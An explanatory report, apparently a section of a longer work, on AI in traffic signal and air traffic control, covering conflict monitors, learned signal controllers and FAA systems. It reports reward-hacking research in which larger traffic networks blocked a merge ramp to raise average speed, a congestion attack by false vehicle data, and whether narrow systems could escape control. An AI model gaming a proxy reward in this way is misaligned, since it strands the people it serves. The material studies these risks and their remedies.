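Actuated control uses a few fixed rules to turn these calls into signal timings. It is the usual method on real streets, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026). Under the rules the Federal Highway Administration describes, each green lasts at least a minimum time. It then continues until the gap between vehicles exceeds a preset limit or the green reaches its maximum time. The clock for the maximum starts only when there is a call for another phase.

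Suppose the minimum green is 8 seconds, the longest permitted gap is 3 seconds and the maximum green is 40 seconds. A driver is waiting on the side street while vehicles on the main road cross the detector 5, 7 and 10 seconds into the green. No vehicle follows within 3 seconds, so the green ends at 13 seconds. If a vehicle had crossed every 2 seconds, the driver on the side street would have waited until the green reached its 40-second maximum.

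### Four ways to set the timings

At junctions with fixed plans, an engineer chooses every signal timing in advance. Most of these junctions have several plans for different times of day. The evening plan might start at 4 p.m. whether or not the roads are busy, and it won't change if a crash sends thousands of extra drivers down a side street.

Adaptive systems adjust signal timings to current traffic. Two of the best known, SCOOT from Britain and SCATS from Sydney, date from the 1970s. SCOOT's detectors are usually well back from the lights, so it can estimate a queue before it forms. Shortly before each planned signal change, it calculates whether changing a few seconds earlier or later would help traffic. SCATS mainly uses detectors at the stop line, which measure how fully vehicles used the last green, and it gives more time to the approaches that need it. Both systems also coordinate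 neighbouring junctions.

Surtrac, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, schedules traffic much as a factory might schedule jobs on a machine. It groups approaching vehicles into clusters and searches for the sequence of green lights that would get them all through with the least total delay. It also sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way, then recalculates every few seconds.

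With reinforcement learning, a program gradually learns which light to show in which situation through practice in a simulator, instead of calculating a schedule from a set of rules about traffic.

| Method | What engineers choose | What the software changes by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plans | Every timing | Nothing, except to switch plans at set times |
| SCOOT and SCATS | Limits and goals | Lengths of greens and coordination between junctions, mostly in small steps |
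| Surtrac | Limits and a measure of delay | The schedule of greens, every few seconds |
| Reinforcement learning | Limits, a reward and a simulator | Whether to keep or change the lights, using a learned rule |

The more automated methods respond better to unexpected traffic, but their behavior is harder to predict. An engineer can read a fixed plan and know what the lights will show at 8 a.m. tomorrow. But engineers have to test a learned rule on many different traffic patterns, and they may still miss an important one.

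### One reinforcement learning decision

Researchers describe the task with a state, an action and a reward. In a simple version, the state is the length of the queue on each approach and which phase is green. Every few seconds, the controller chooses between two actions, keeping that phase or changing to another.

One common reward is the negative of the number of waiting vehicles, so shorter queues score higher. Another is the reduction in total waiting time. A third is "pressure", which compares the number of vehicles queuing to enter the junction with the number on the roads they want to enter. If the reward is badly chosen, the system can learn to do something its designers did not intend.

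The action with the best immediate reward isn't always the best one. Suppose the main road has a green light and one waiting vehicle, while the side street has six. Two vehicles can leave in each five-second step, and changing the lights takes one step, during which no vehicles move. No more vehicles arrive.

If the controller keeps the main road green for one more step and then changes, the numbers still waiting after each step are 6, 6, 4, 2 and 0. The rewards add up to −18.

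If it changes immediately, the numbers are 7, 5, 3, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 17, for a total reward of −17. Changing immediately gives a worse reward in the first step but a better total. It also leaves the one driver on the main road waiting through five steps so that six others can go first.

The controller starts training by acting more or less at random. After enough simulated traffic, it can choose well in situations like this without calculating the whole sequence. Its developers decide whether it continues to learn after installation.

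### Has reinforcement learning left the simulator?

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) tested a learned controller in a simulator that used demand patterns from real traffic. The controller was trained with PPO, a method that limits how much each round of training can change the controller's behaviour. The learned controller did significantly better than both a fixed plan and an actuated controller, while keeping to realistic limits on signal timings and without needing to know what traffic was coming.

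Comparing reinforcement learning with actuated control was important because fixed plans ignore the traffic and are fairly easy to beat. *Evaluating the Robustness* points out that researchers often use fixed plans as the main comparison, even though most drivers encounter actuated control.

But the test covered only one junction. A controller could clear its own queue quickly by sending everyone into a queue at the next junction, and a one-junction simulation would record this as a success. The paper leaves coordination between junctions to future work.

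The two papers also differ on how ready the technology is. The first describes its controller as suitable for real-world deployment, while *Evaluating the Robustness* says several challenges remain before reinforcement learning is ready for real streets. Neither paper surveys what cities use, so they don't rule out trials at live junctions. Their evidence for reinforcement learning seems to come from simulated drivers, who may not behave like real ones.

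### The conflict monitor

A separate device in the roadside cabinet, called a conflict monitor, can override whatever software sets the signal timings. It checks the signals at the junction, and if it detects conflicting greens, it takes over from the controller and makes the lights flash. Many manufacturers call it a malfunction management unit, and Washington State's transport department treats the two terms as synonyms (WSDOT, 2024).

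NEMA's *Traffic Controller Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements* (2021), an American equipment standard, lists the controller and the monitor as separate units, which lets the monitor catch faults that the controller can't detect in itself. Eberle Design's *NSM-3E Signal Monitor Unit Operations Manual* explains that conflicting signals can come from a faulty controller, or from faulty lamp power switches or bad wiring even when the timing software is working perfectly.

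In Texas, the lights must then flash red in every direction, according to TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual*. American drivers treat a flashing red light as a stop sign, so traffic can still get through, but slowly.

Cities also check that the monitor works. The City of Toronto's *Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012) includes a test that displays conflicting signals at the junction to confirm that they trigger the monitor. A police officer directs traffic during the test.

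### What the monitor can and can't prevent

The monitor limits the worst combination of signals that any timing software can display for more than a moment. A standard American junction has eight phases, four for the main road and four for the cross street. Each phase can be green or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations.

Only 17 of the 256 possible combinations of greens are safe. The four phases on each road form two pairs, and the two phases in a pair conflict with each other. A safe display can therefore have at most one green from each pair, and all its greens must be on the same road. That allows 8 combinations with two greens, 8 with one and 1 with none. The other 239 would give conflicting traffic a green at the same time.

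A normal controller blocks those 239 combinations itself. If it fails to, the monitor detects the conflict within a fraction of a second and starts the flashing. Because the monitor checks the lamps rather than the software, this protection is the same whether the timings come from a fixed plan, a neural network or a random number generator.

Timing software can't easily get around this either, because on many monitors technicians set the permitted combinations with wire links on a physical card. The controller and monitor exchange data, but the controller can't change those links by choosing a different light pattern.

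The monitor will allow two conflicting phases to be green at once if a technician mistakenly marks them as compatible. It also can't stop a driver who ignores a red light.

The conflict monitor does not protect against long delays. If five vehicles a minute arrive on a side street and the software never gives them a green light, 300 vehicles will be waiting after an hour. The monitor will not have intervened, because the lights never showed conflicting signals.

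The maximum green can limit this kind of failure. Suppose a junction serves four phases in turn, each with a maximum green of 40 seconds, followed by 6 seconds of yellow and red clearance. A driver who arrives just as their green ends waits at most 6 + 3 × 46 = 144 seconds for the next one. This limit holds only if the developers make the software send its requests through a controller that enforces the maximum and serves every call. The maximum doesn't guarantee that each green will be long enough to clear the queue.

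Engineers can put a learned controller at a junction without relying on it to prevent conflicting green lights, but they still have to trust or check how long it makes people wait.

### Green Light, Surtrac and City Brain

The best-known AI project for traffic lights recommends timing changes but does not control the lights directly. Google Research's *Green Light* describes a service that uses driving patterns from Google Maps to work out how a city's lights currently behave and where better timings could reduce stops. For example, it might recommend adding a few seconds of green to one approach to an intersection. The city's engineers accept or reject each recommendation, and can make the change with their existing equipment in as little as five minutes.

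Seattle was Google's first partner city in North America, and its Department of Transportation (2024) likewise describes Green Light as a source of data that helps it adjust signal timings. Green Light had reached 114 junctions in Boston by May 2025, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025), and Google Research now says it has reached more than 100 cities.

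Google reports a potential for up to 30% fewer stops and 10% lower greenhouse gas emissions at coordinated junctions, where neighbouring lights work together. These are its own early figures, and most junctions may gain less than the maximum. The emissions figure also relies on a model that treats all traffic as one type of vehicle. A police commissioner in Kolkata calls the results at 13 junctions excellent, but his evidence is feedback from commuters and traffic staff.

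An engineer's approval doesn't guarantee that a new signal timing is better. Google's researchers studied changes to signal plans at more than 9,900 junctions in 10 cities over about 40 days and found that many of the changes increased delays. Green Light measures traffic again a few weeks after a city accepts a recommendation, so engineers can reverse a bad change.

Surtrac has more authority because it runs the lights directly. Its developers first tried it in 2012 at nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty neighbourhood. They measured the results themselves by driving the main routes before and after the change, and reported that travel times fell by about 25% and waiting times by about 40%. They compared Surtrac with the neighbourhood's previous timing plans, so the results don't show how it would compare with another adaptive system.

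Hangzhou's City Brain, which the Chinese technology company Alibaba launched in 2016, combines camera footage with other traffic data, alerts the police to accidents and adjusts lights across parts of the city. By Alibaba's own account, traffic in one pilot district moved about 15% faster. A simple comparison of speeds before and after can't separate the software's effect from that of roadworks, new metro lines or changes in how many people drive.

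All three results are plausible, since even small improvements over an outdated plan can save a lot of time. But they cover only stops, speed and delay, so they don't show whether the junctions had fewer crashes.

### Why air traffic control is different

A road junction can fall back on flashing red lights, which is fairly safe because cars can stop. Air traffic control has no equivalent, because aircraft in flight can't stop. Controllers can keep planes on the ground, but they still have to guide the ones already in the air.

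Air traffic controllers direct aircraft by giving pilots clearances, such as permission to climb to a certain height. Software warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close (conflict alerts), estimates where each aircraft will be in the next few minutes (trajectory prediction), and proposes a landing order (arrival sequencing).

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, write that no system in operation automates a controller's decisions. They say existing tools identify conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest what to do. This description is slightly too strong for arrivals, where software suggests a landing order, but the controller still decides which instructions will achieve it.

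TCAS, an onboard collision-avoidance system, is the closest equivalent in aviation to a conflict monitor. If two planes get dangerously close, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, and pilots must follow it even if a controller has told them to do the opposite. TCAS is a last resort and doesn't issue clearances or manage traffic. It can coordinate the two planes' movements only if both have working equipment.

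### Project Bluebird's trainee controllers

Some researchers want software to make a controller's decisions. Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, Britain's main provider of air traffic services. According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), the project's core goal is to provide an environment for training and testing AI agents for air traffic control. The project has built a detailed simulation of the airspace that London's area control centre manages. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes this simulation as a way to explore more automation safely.

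Carvell and colleagues gave two agents a version of the exam that NATS uses for new trainees. One agent, Hawk, follows rules that the team developed with expert controllers. The other, Falcon, searches for efficient flight paths by repeatedly adjusting a plan and keeping the better versions. Each agent handled three 30-minute simulations while instructors watched, and a certified assessor then decided whether it had performed satisfactorily in each skill.

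| Was the agent satisfactory? | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A trainee has to be satisfactory in every skill, so neither agent passed. Hawk improved a lot after its developers revised its rules, but it still failed on safety.

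The assessors' comments recorded no case in which either agent let aircraft get closer than the minimum distance. On this course, aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. But trainees also learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more.

Two aircraft on course to pass 6 nautical miles apart at the same height would not break the rule, but a change in the wind or a slow response from a pilot could bring them too close. A good controller would put one of them 1,000 feet higher. The assessor found six cases in which Hawk failed to ensure separation in this sense, and one unsafe clearance.

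Both agents would have scored perfectly on a safety test that only counted near misses, but human instructors found a weakness that the count would not have shown. This is a good reason to be careful with simulated results for road signals too.

The exam was also easier than the real job. It covered an early stage of training in fictional airspace, and the agents sent instructions through software instead of talking to pilots. Neither agent was a neural network, so the results don't show how well a machine learning system would do.

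### The FAA's plans in 2026

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has introduced an AI system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) for planning the flow of air traffic across the country. Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, built it under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

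SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including flight schedules, weather and controller staffing, to predict where the airspace will become too crowded. Before flights take off, it might suggest sending some of them around a line of storms. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls SMART a "planning layer" and says air traffic controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft.

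The system began operating around Washington, D.C., in September 2026. On 10 November the FAA extended it to all 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic between airports (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

Suggestions from the FAA's SMART AI system go through several people. ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) explains that specialists near Washington analyse the data and send recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them on to local facilities for consideration. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), the head of Air Space Intelligence says that "the machine never makes a decision". He has an obvious interest in reassuring the public, but the chain of approval ABC News describes supports his claim.

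The FAA says that SMART helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington trial and saved an average of 10 minutes on each. That is few flights for a country with tens of thousands a day, and the agency was measuring its own system.

Critics worry more about how the FAA introduced SMART than about whether it will take over. The controllers' union had no part in its design, testing or implementation, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). In October, House Democrats asked for an official audit because they were concerned that the software might interfere with controllers' decisions or invent safety-critical information. Three days after SMART expanded nationally, a communications failure grounded flights across the country, but the FAA's head traced it to a router installation, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes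 behind November national ground stop* (2026).

The FAA says managers at its command centre will use another new system, FMDS, to adjust schedules and flight paths when the airspace gets congested. FedScoop's *FAA tech teams to partner with AI vendors on customized ATC software* (2026) reports that contractors have also built simulations of the national airspace from more than 20 years of data, though in April the FAA was still asking Congress for money to develop the software it wanted.

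None of these systems issues clearances by itself. SMART can influence which route a flight takes and when it leaves, but a controller still has to tell the pilot to turn, climb or descend.

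## How can AI traffic control do harm?

Faulty signal-timing software mainly makes people wait, because the conflict monitor guards against conflicting greens at a road junction. A long wait can still be dangerous. It can hold up an ambulance, and a driver who has sat at a red light for ten minutes may decide it is broken and drive through.

### A side street that never gets a green light

A specification error can make some drivers wait forever. Suppose a busy main road crosses a side street where one car is waiting. The main road always has a queue, and one car leaves it every 2 seconds while its light is green. Serving the car on the side street takes 10 seconds, 8 to change the lights over and back and 2 for the car to go. In that time, 5 cars could leave the main road.

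If engineers reward the controller for the number of cars it serves, switching to let one car out of the side street earns 1 point and staying with the main road earns 5, so the controller never switches. A longer queue on the side street makes no difference, because switching always means that 4 fewer cars get through. Serving 20 cars there, for example, would take 48 seconds, in which 24 cars could get through on the main road.

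Cars on the side street therefore wait, with no time limit, until the main road's queue clears. Penalising the controller for the number of waiting cars, another common reward, gives the same result, because that number falls faster when the main road keeps the green light.

A maximum red time fixes this case. The city could require the controller to serve the side street at least once every two minutes, whatever the reward favours. The cost falls on the main road:

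| Rule | Main-road cars per hour | Side-street cars per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maximum red | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |
| One car served every 2 minutes | 1,650 | 30 | 1,680 |
| One car served every minute | 1,500 | 60 | 1,560 |

The two-minute rule reduces the junction's capacity by about 7%, and the one-minute rule by about 13%. Most cities would accept some loss of capacity to avoid stranding people, but someone has to decide how much.

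The rule also doesn't guarantee that the side street will clear. If two cars arrive there every two minutes and the controller lets out only one, a queue builds up. Letting out the second car wouldn't raise the controller's score, because that car counts for no more than the main-road car it would delay.

Engineers could change the reward instead. If they penalised the square of each driver's wait, one driver waiting 5 minutes would count as much as 100 drivers waiting 30 seconds each, so the controller would eventually switch the lights. But a limit on how long a light can stay red is easier to check, because an engineer can test it without understanding the rule the controller has learned.

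### Cars that learned to block a ramp

Simple arithmetic is enough to predict the side-street error. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studies errors that appeared only when the software became more capable.

In one simulation, cars joined a highway from a ramp. Most cars followed a standard model of human driving. A program trained with reinforcement learning controlled the acceleration of the rest. It received the position and speed of each car it controlled and of the cars directly ahead of and behind it.

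The researchers wanted short journeys without much hard acceleration, but they deliberately gave the program a slightly different reward that used average speed instead of travel time. They trained neural networks of many sizes on that reward.

Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Average speed went up because the highway cars, which far outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room. Average travel time got much worse because the people on the ramp were stuck.

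Suppose, for example, that 18 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp. If the 2 cars merge, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second, so the average speed is 20. If the 2 cars stop on the ramp, the other 18 travel at 25, and the average over all 20 cars is 22.5. The program therefore earns a higher score when the 2 cars stay stopped, even though they will never arrive.

The change came suddenly as the networks grew, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. A city that had tested a small network and found that it merged well would have had little warning about how a larger one would behave. Letting the program control acceleration more finely also made the results worse by the measure the researchers cared about, even though its reward stayed about the same.

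The researchers tried four flawed rewards in traffic. The one that penalized acceleration too little did no damage, but the other three caused failures. One rewarded average speed, one penalized lane changes too little, and one measured speed only near the merge. A city could easily make the last mistake by putting its speed sensors only on highways, which would reward the system for pushing congestion onto local streets.

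Pan and colleagues also tested ways to detect the bad programs automatically, giving each detector one trusted program for comparison. When average speed was the reward, the detectors ranked a bad program as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53% to 71% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 50% for guessing.

The software in this experiment drove cars, not traffic lights. But many highway ramps have signals, and a signal controller rewarded for average speed could get the same result by keeping the ramp signal red. Operators could still switch this controller off, as they could the one that hid its queue from a camera.

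### Later work on the same problem

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reproduced the failure in the same traffic simulation and found a way to prevent it. They reasoned that a designer would choose average speed because higher average speeds go with shorter journeys when cars drive as people do. This correlation fails only when a program finds behaviour that human drivers almost never show, such as stopping on a ramp indefinitely.

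Their remedy is to penalise the program for spending its time in situations that are rare under ordinary driving, called the base policy. Training maximises:

reward − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Under ordinary driving, r is the correlation between the flawed reward and the true objective, and σ measures how much the flawed reward varies. χ² measures how far the program's mix of situations differs from the ordinary mix. If the correlation is perfect, λ is zero and the program needs no restraint.

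For example, suppose human drivers spend 1% of their time stopped on the ramp. If the program's cars spend 2% of their time there but otherwise drive like humans, √χ² is about 0.1. If they spend 50%, it is about 4.9. The program therefore incurs almost no penalty for departing slightly from human driving, but a much larger one for blocking the ramp.

The table shows how each kind of driving scored on the true objective, in thousands. Scores closer to zero are better.

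| Driving | Score |
|---|---|
| Human-like driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed with the penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true objective | −0.93 |

Training on average speed alone made the result about 25 times worse than human-like driving, while adding the penalty made it about twice as good as human-like driving. A simpler penalty, which compares only the program's actions with a human driver's, did nearly as well in traffic, with a score of −1.29. Both penalty results use the strength that worked best for each penalty, which a designer who can't measure the true objective would find harder to choose.

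In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) argue that this method gives only a weak guarantee if the true objective differs from the reward in an unexpected way. They instead train the program against the worst objective that still has the assumed correlation with its reward. They report that their approach had better worst-case results than the earlier method across five test environments.

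Another approach is to repair the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) trains a program on the same average-speed reward. The method then collects judgements on whether the program drives better or worse than a reference driver, and uses them to learn a correction that mainly lowers the reward for the bad behaviour. The repaired reward produced better driving than the reference. In traffic, though, after the first two corrections it only matched an existing method that learns the whole reward from such judgements. The judgements came from simulated human preferences based on the true objective, so real people's judgements might be less consistent.

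These remedies make the 2022 result less alarming, at least in simulation. Laidlaw's and Liu's methods need a reasonable driving policy to stay close to. For traffic signals, engineers could use the actuated control already at the junction as the base policy, but staying close to it would also limit how much the new controller could improve on it.

Better rewards remain important because the programs that maximize them are improving. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) reports that a method using language models substantially outperformed reinforcement learning on a traffic-merging task from the same family, given the same amount of simulated practice.

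### Forecasts that change the traffic

A weather forecast leaves the weather unchanged, but drivers who see a traffic forecast may change their routes, and the traffic changes with them.

Perdomo and colleagues formalized this problem in 2020 and called it performative prediction. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the prediction as one of the causes of the outcome.

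Suppose 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city centre every morning by one of two routes. With x drivers on route A, the trip takes 10 + x/50 minutes. With y drivers on route B, it takes 18 + y/100 minutes. One morning the drivers split evenly, so A takes 20 minutes and B takes 23.

A navigation app measures these times correctly and advises everyone to take A. If all the drivers follow this advice, it makes the app's forecast wrong, because A then takes 30 minutes while B, now empty, would take 18.

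The size of the error depends on how many of the 500 drivers on B use the app:

| Drivers who switch from B to A | Time on A | Time on B | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 min | 23 min | 21.5 min |
| 100 | 22 min | 22 min | 22 min |
| 300 | 26 min | 20 min | 24.8 min |
| 500 | 30 min | 18 min (empty) | 30 min |

An app with few users could give this advice for years without causing trouble, but the same advice could cause a jam once the app became popular. If the city's hospital is on route A, an ambulance trip that used to take 20 minutes might take 30.

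Updating the forecast every day may not help. The next morning the app has new measurements, 30 minutes for A and 18 for B, so it sends everyone to B. B then takes 28 minutes and A would take 10, so the following day it sends everyone back to A. Each forecast is badly wrong because it relies on the previous day's travel times, which were measured accurately but change when everyone switches routes.

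The app can avoid this problem by giving a forecast that stays true after drivers act on it. With 600 drivers on A and 400 on B, both routes take 22 minutes. If the app forecasts 22 minutes for each, nobody has a reason to switch and the forecast comes true. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes this as a fixed point, where predictions match the outcomes that result from acting on them.

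But a stable forecast isn't necessarily the best one for drivers. At the stable point the average trip takes 22 minutes, compared with 21.5 minutes for the original even split. The average is lowest, at just under 21.5 minutes, when about 467 drivers take A. To maintain that split, some drivers would have to stay on B for about 23 minutes when they could see that A takes about 19. An app that serves each driver separately would have trouble recommending B to them.

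Forecast accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a traffic system does good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) concludes, in a more general setting, that a predictor can be well calibrated to the outcomes it causes and still do as badly as possible on the error measure its designers want to minimise.

Much of the research on how to handle the effect looks for methods that reach a stable point. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* objects that this treats the effect as a technical problem to solve, when every machine learning system in use has it to some degree. It argues that the institutions using such systems should stay continuously involved. The two approaches seem compatible for a city. An app could split its advice between the routes, and the transport department could keep checking where the traffic goes.

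Signal timings can cause the same feedback. If a controller shortens the wait on one road, more drivers may start to use that road. A simulator that uses the same number of cars on each road every day will not show this, even if its simulated drivers behave realistically.

### False data from a connected vehicle

An attacker could also misuse a signal controller by sending it false information. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studied this in a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation.

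In that system, vehicles broadcast their position and speed by radio, and equipment at the junction uses the data to time the lights. The planning software calculates a schedule and is not a neural network. In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, the system cut total delay by 26.6%.

Chen and colleagues assumed that an attacker controlled the communication device in one vehicle, either the attacker's own or somebody else's. The system checks a digital signature on each message to confirm who sent it, but this check would not catch the attacker's false messages, because they would come from a genuine device with a valid signature.

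In simulations, false data from one vehicle increased total delay under a traffic control system by up to 68.1%. The system normally cut delay by 26.6%, so at worst the attack made delay about 23% higher than under the old signals. In a simulation of a real junction, queues grew until they blocked whole approaches, and during the jam 22% of vehicles took more than 7 minutes to make a trip that normally took half a minute.

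The attack could only cause delay. Hardware at the junction enforced the minimum and maximum length of each green light regardless of what the planning software requested, and false vehicle positions can't make the software turn conflicting lights green. Junctions that take no data from vehicles aren't exposed to this attack.

Chen and colleagues recommended three defences: planning methods that are harder to mislead, more powerful roadside equipment, and checks against sensors that the city controls. They expected the planning methods to matter for a long time, because it could take thirty years for 95% of vehicles to have the technology, and until then the software has to estimate where the other vehicles are.

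*Congestion Attack Detection in Intelligent Traffic Signal System* (Xiang, Niu and colleagues, 2021) later presented a way to detect such attacks on the same system, and warned that congestion at one junction could set off failures across a road network. *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* (2022) deals with a different attack, in which false satellite signals cause a vehicle to miscalculate its position. The proposed defence uses roadside units as an independent source of position data.

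Independent data helps because an attacker who controls one car's messages doesn't automatically control the detector in the road. This protection would be weaker if a city removed its detectors to save money once enough cars were connected.

A learned controller that used the same messages would need the same protection. Training it on genuine messages would not teach it to detect false ones, and engineers might find it harder to work out which false messages could mislead it.

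### The UK air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

Software can also do a lot of harm by stopping. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the system that processes flight plans for UK airspace failed. It was conventional software following rules that programmers had written, not AI, so we can't infer from it how often AI fails. But the failure shows how much can depend on one narrow system.

The official account is the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel the regulator appointed. For each flight, the airline files a plan listing waypoints, which are named positions along the route. A European system adds more waypoints and passes the plan to each country the flight will cross. Software at NATS, Britain's main air traffic service, then works out which part of the route is in UK airspace and sends that part to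 the controllers' workstations.

That morning the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and then looked for where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidates because the European system had added them and they weren't in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did include DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it.

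The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep false information from reaching the controllers. A backup system took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand and could process about 60 an hour, compared with about 800 for the software in a busy period. Controllers still gave every instruction to pilots and had up to four hours of stored flight data. Those data would soon have become inaccurate without updates, so NATS limited the number of flights. The limit for all UK airspace was 360 flights an hour at 11:00 and 30 by 13:00. The last restrictions ended at 18:03.

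The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, some of them for several days. Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* divides the passenger estimate into 300,000 people with cancelled flights, 95,000 with delays of over three hours and 300,000 with shorter delays. The panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. There were no reports of safety incidents directly caused by the failure.

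Stopping was therefore safe in the sense that matters most in aviation, but still very harmful. One airline representative told the panel that "safety cannot be an excuse for inefficiency."

People were slow to fix the problem because few understood how the systems fitted together. The engineer who could fully restart the software was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. Restarting didn't help, because another system kept sending the same flight plan. NATS contacted the manufacturer more than four hours after the failure began, and the manufacturer estimates it found the solution within 30 minutes.

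Staff could not have replaced the software by working manually. NATS calculated, and the panel accepted, that replacing 80% of the software's capacity would take about 200 extra staff, and that so much typing would introduce too many errors. Once a service has grown by relying on automation, the people in charge may not be able to do the software's job when it stops.

None of the more than 15 million flight plans the software had already processed contained this combination of waypoints, so its long record of success gave little information about how it would handle one that did. NATS had asked the manufacturer to allow for duplicate codes, but the programmers missed the necessary step and testing didn't reveal the mistake.

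The backup failed because it ran the same software as the main system. It protected against a broken computer or a power cut, but any flight plan that stopped the main system would also stop the backup. NATS uses different software for its backups in radio and radar, where a failure would be more dangerous, and said that doing the same for flight plans would be very expensive.

NATS argued that stopping and alerting an engineer was the safest choice because the software couldn't determine whether one plan was faulty or many. The panel thought the software should have set the faulty plan aside and carried on. The panel's view is more convincing for a single faulty plan, but setting plans aside could be dangerous if the fault were widespread and controllers didn't know which flights were missing.

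A machine learning system in the same position might not have stopped. A neural network usually returns an answer even when its input is unlike anything in its training data, so it might have chosen a wrong exit point and passed it on. Flights would have continued, but a controller could have been working with the wrong route. Engineers using such a model would need separate checks to reject implausible output, and a way to keep some traffic moving when they do.

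The regulator had not audited the changes to the flight-plan software, largely because it expected a failure to have little effect on safety. The lack of safety incidents supported that expectation. The panel recommended that the regulator also consider the potential loss of airspace capacity when it decides which systems to audit.

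## Does the limit still hold when general models take over these tasks?

An ordinary weather model can't escape human control because it lacks the aims, knowledge, planning and nearly all the means it would need. Developers are now broadening these systems, and whether this limit still holds depends on how they do it. They can train one weather model to forecast waves and air pollution too. They can have a language model operate narrow tools, such as a forecasting model or software for planning signal timings. Or they can give a language model the whole job, such as choosing which light turns green.

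| Change | Knowledge | Actions | Planning | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weather model also forecasts waves and pollution | Still only physical | Still only forecasts | Still none | Tests on past weather; anyone can download it |
| A language model operates narrow tools | Broad | Whatever its tools and permissions allow | Whatever the language model can do | Google's Gemini app presents AI forecasts; researchers are studying tools for signals |
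| A language model chooses the lights | Broad | Light patterns, and sometimes messages to other junctions | Mostly one decision at a time | Ten junctions in a Chinese city, under human supervision |

### One model for weather, waves and air pollution

Aurora is a Microsoft weather model that can also forecast other parts of the environment. *MAUSAM* (2025), a comparison of AI models on the South Asian monsoon, calls it one of the first foundation models for weather. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and then adapt it to several tasks.

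*A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, describes how Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues built the model. They first trained its 1.3 billion parameters on more than a million hours of data, including past forecasts, reconstructions of past weather and climate simulations, which took about two and a half weeks on 32 chips. They then fine-tuned the model separately for air pollution, ocean waves, cyclone tracks and detailed weather forecasts. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than the first stage because the model has already learned how the atmosphere moves.

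Aurora matched or beat the physics-based system of Europe's Copernicus service on 74% of air pollution measures and ran about 50,000 times faster, but the Copernicus system was better at forecasting pollution in the lower atmosphere 12 hours ahead. Aurora also matched or beat ECMWF's model on 86% of wave measures. It forecast the tracks of cyclones in 2022 and 2023 better than seven official forecasting centres on every measure the researchers compared.

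Air pollution forecasting is the most relevant of these tasks to the question of control, because people cause much of the pollution. Nitrogen dioxide is high over crowded cities, and pollution changed in complicated ways during the COVID-19 pandemic. Aurora's pollution data therefore contain more traces of human activity than its temperature and wind data do. But they still only give amounts of gas and dust at points on a map, and contain nothing about the people who run Aurora or how they could turn it off.

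Aurora's actions and planning haven't changed either. *MAUSAM* lists the weather version's outputs as temperature, wind, pressure, humidity and a measure of the height of each pressure level. Like other AI weather models, Aurora makes longer forecasts by repeatedly predicting the next few hours.

A model with this many uses may no longer count as narrow, but it still has every limit that keeps it from escaping control. An inspector would learn more from examining the model's inputs and outputs than from knowing whether it is classified as narrow.

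The risk of accidents may change more. Several forecasts now start from the same trained network, so an error from the first stage of training could affect a storm warning, a shipping forecast and a smog alert at once.

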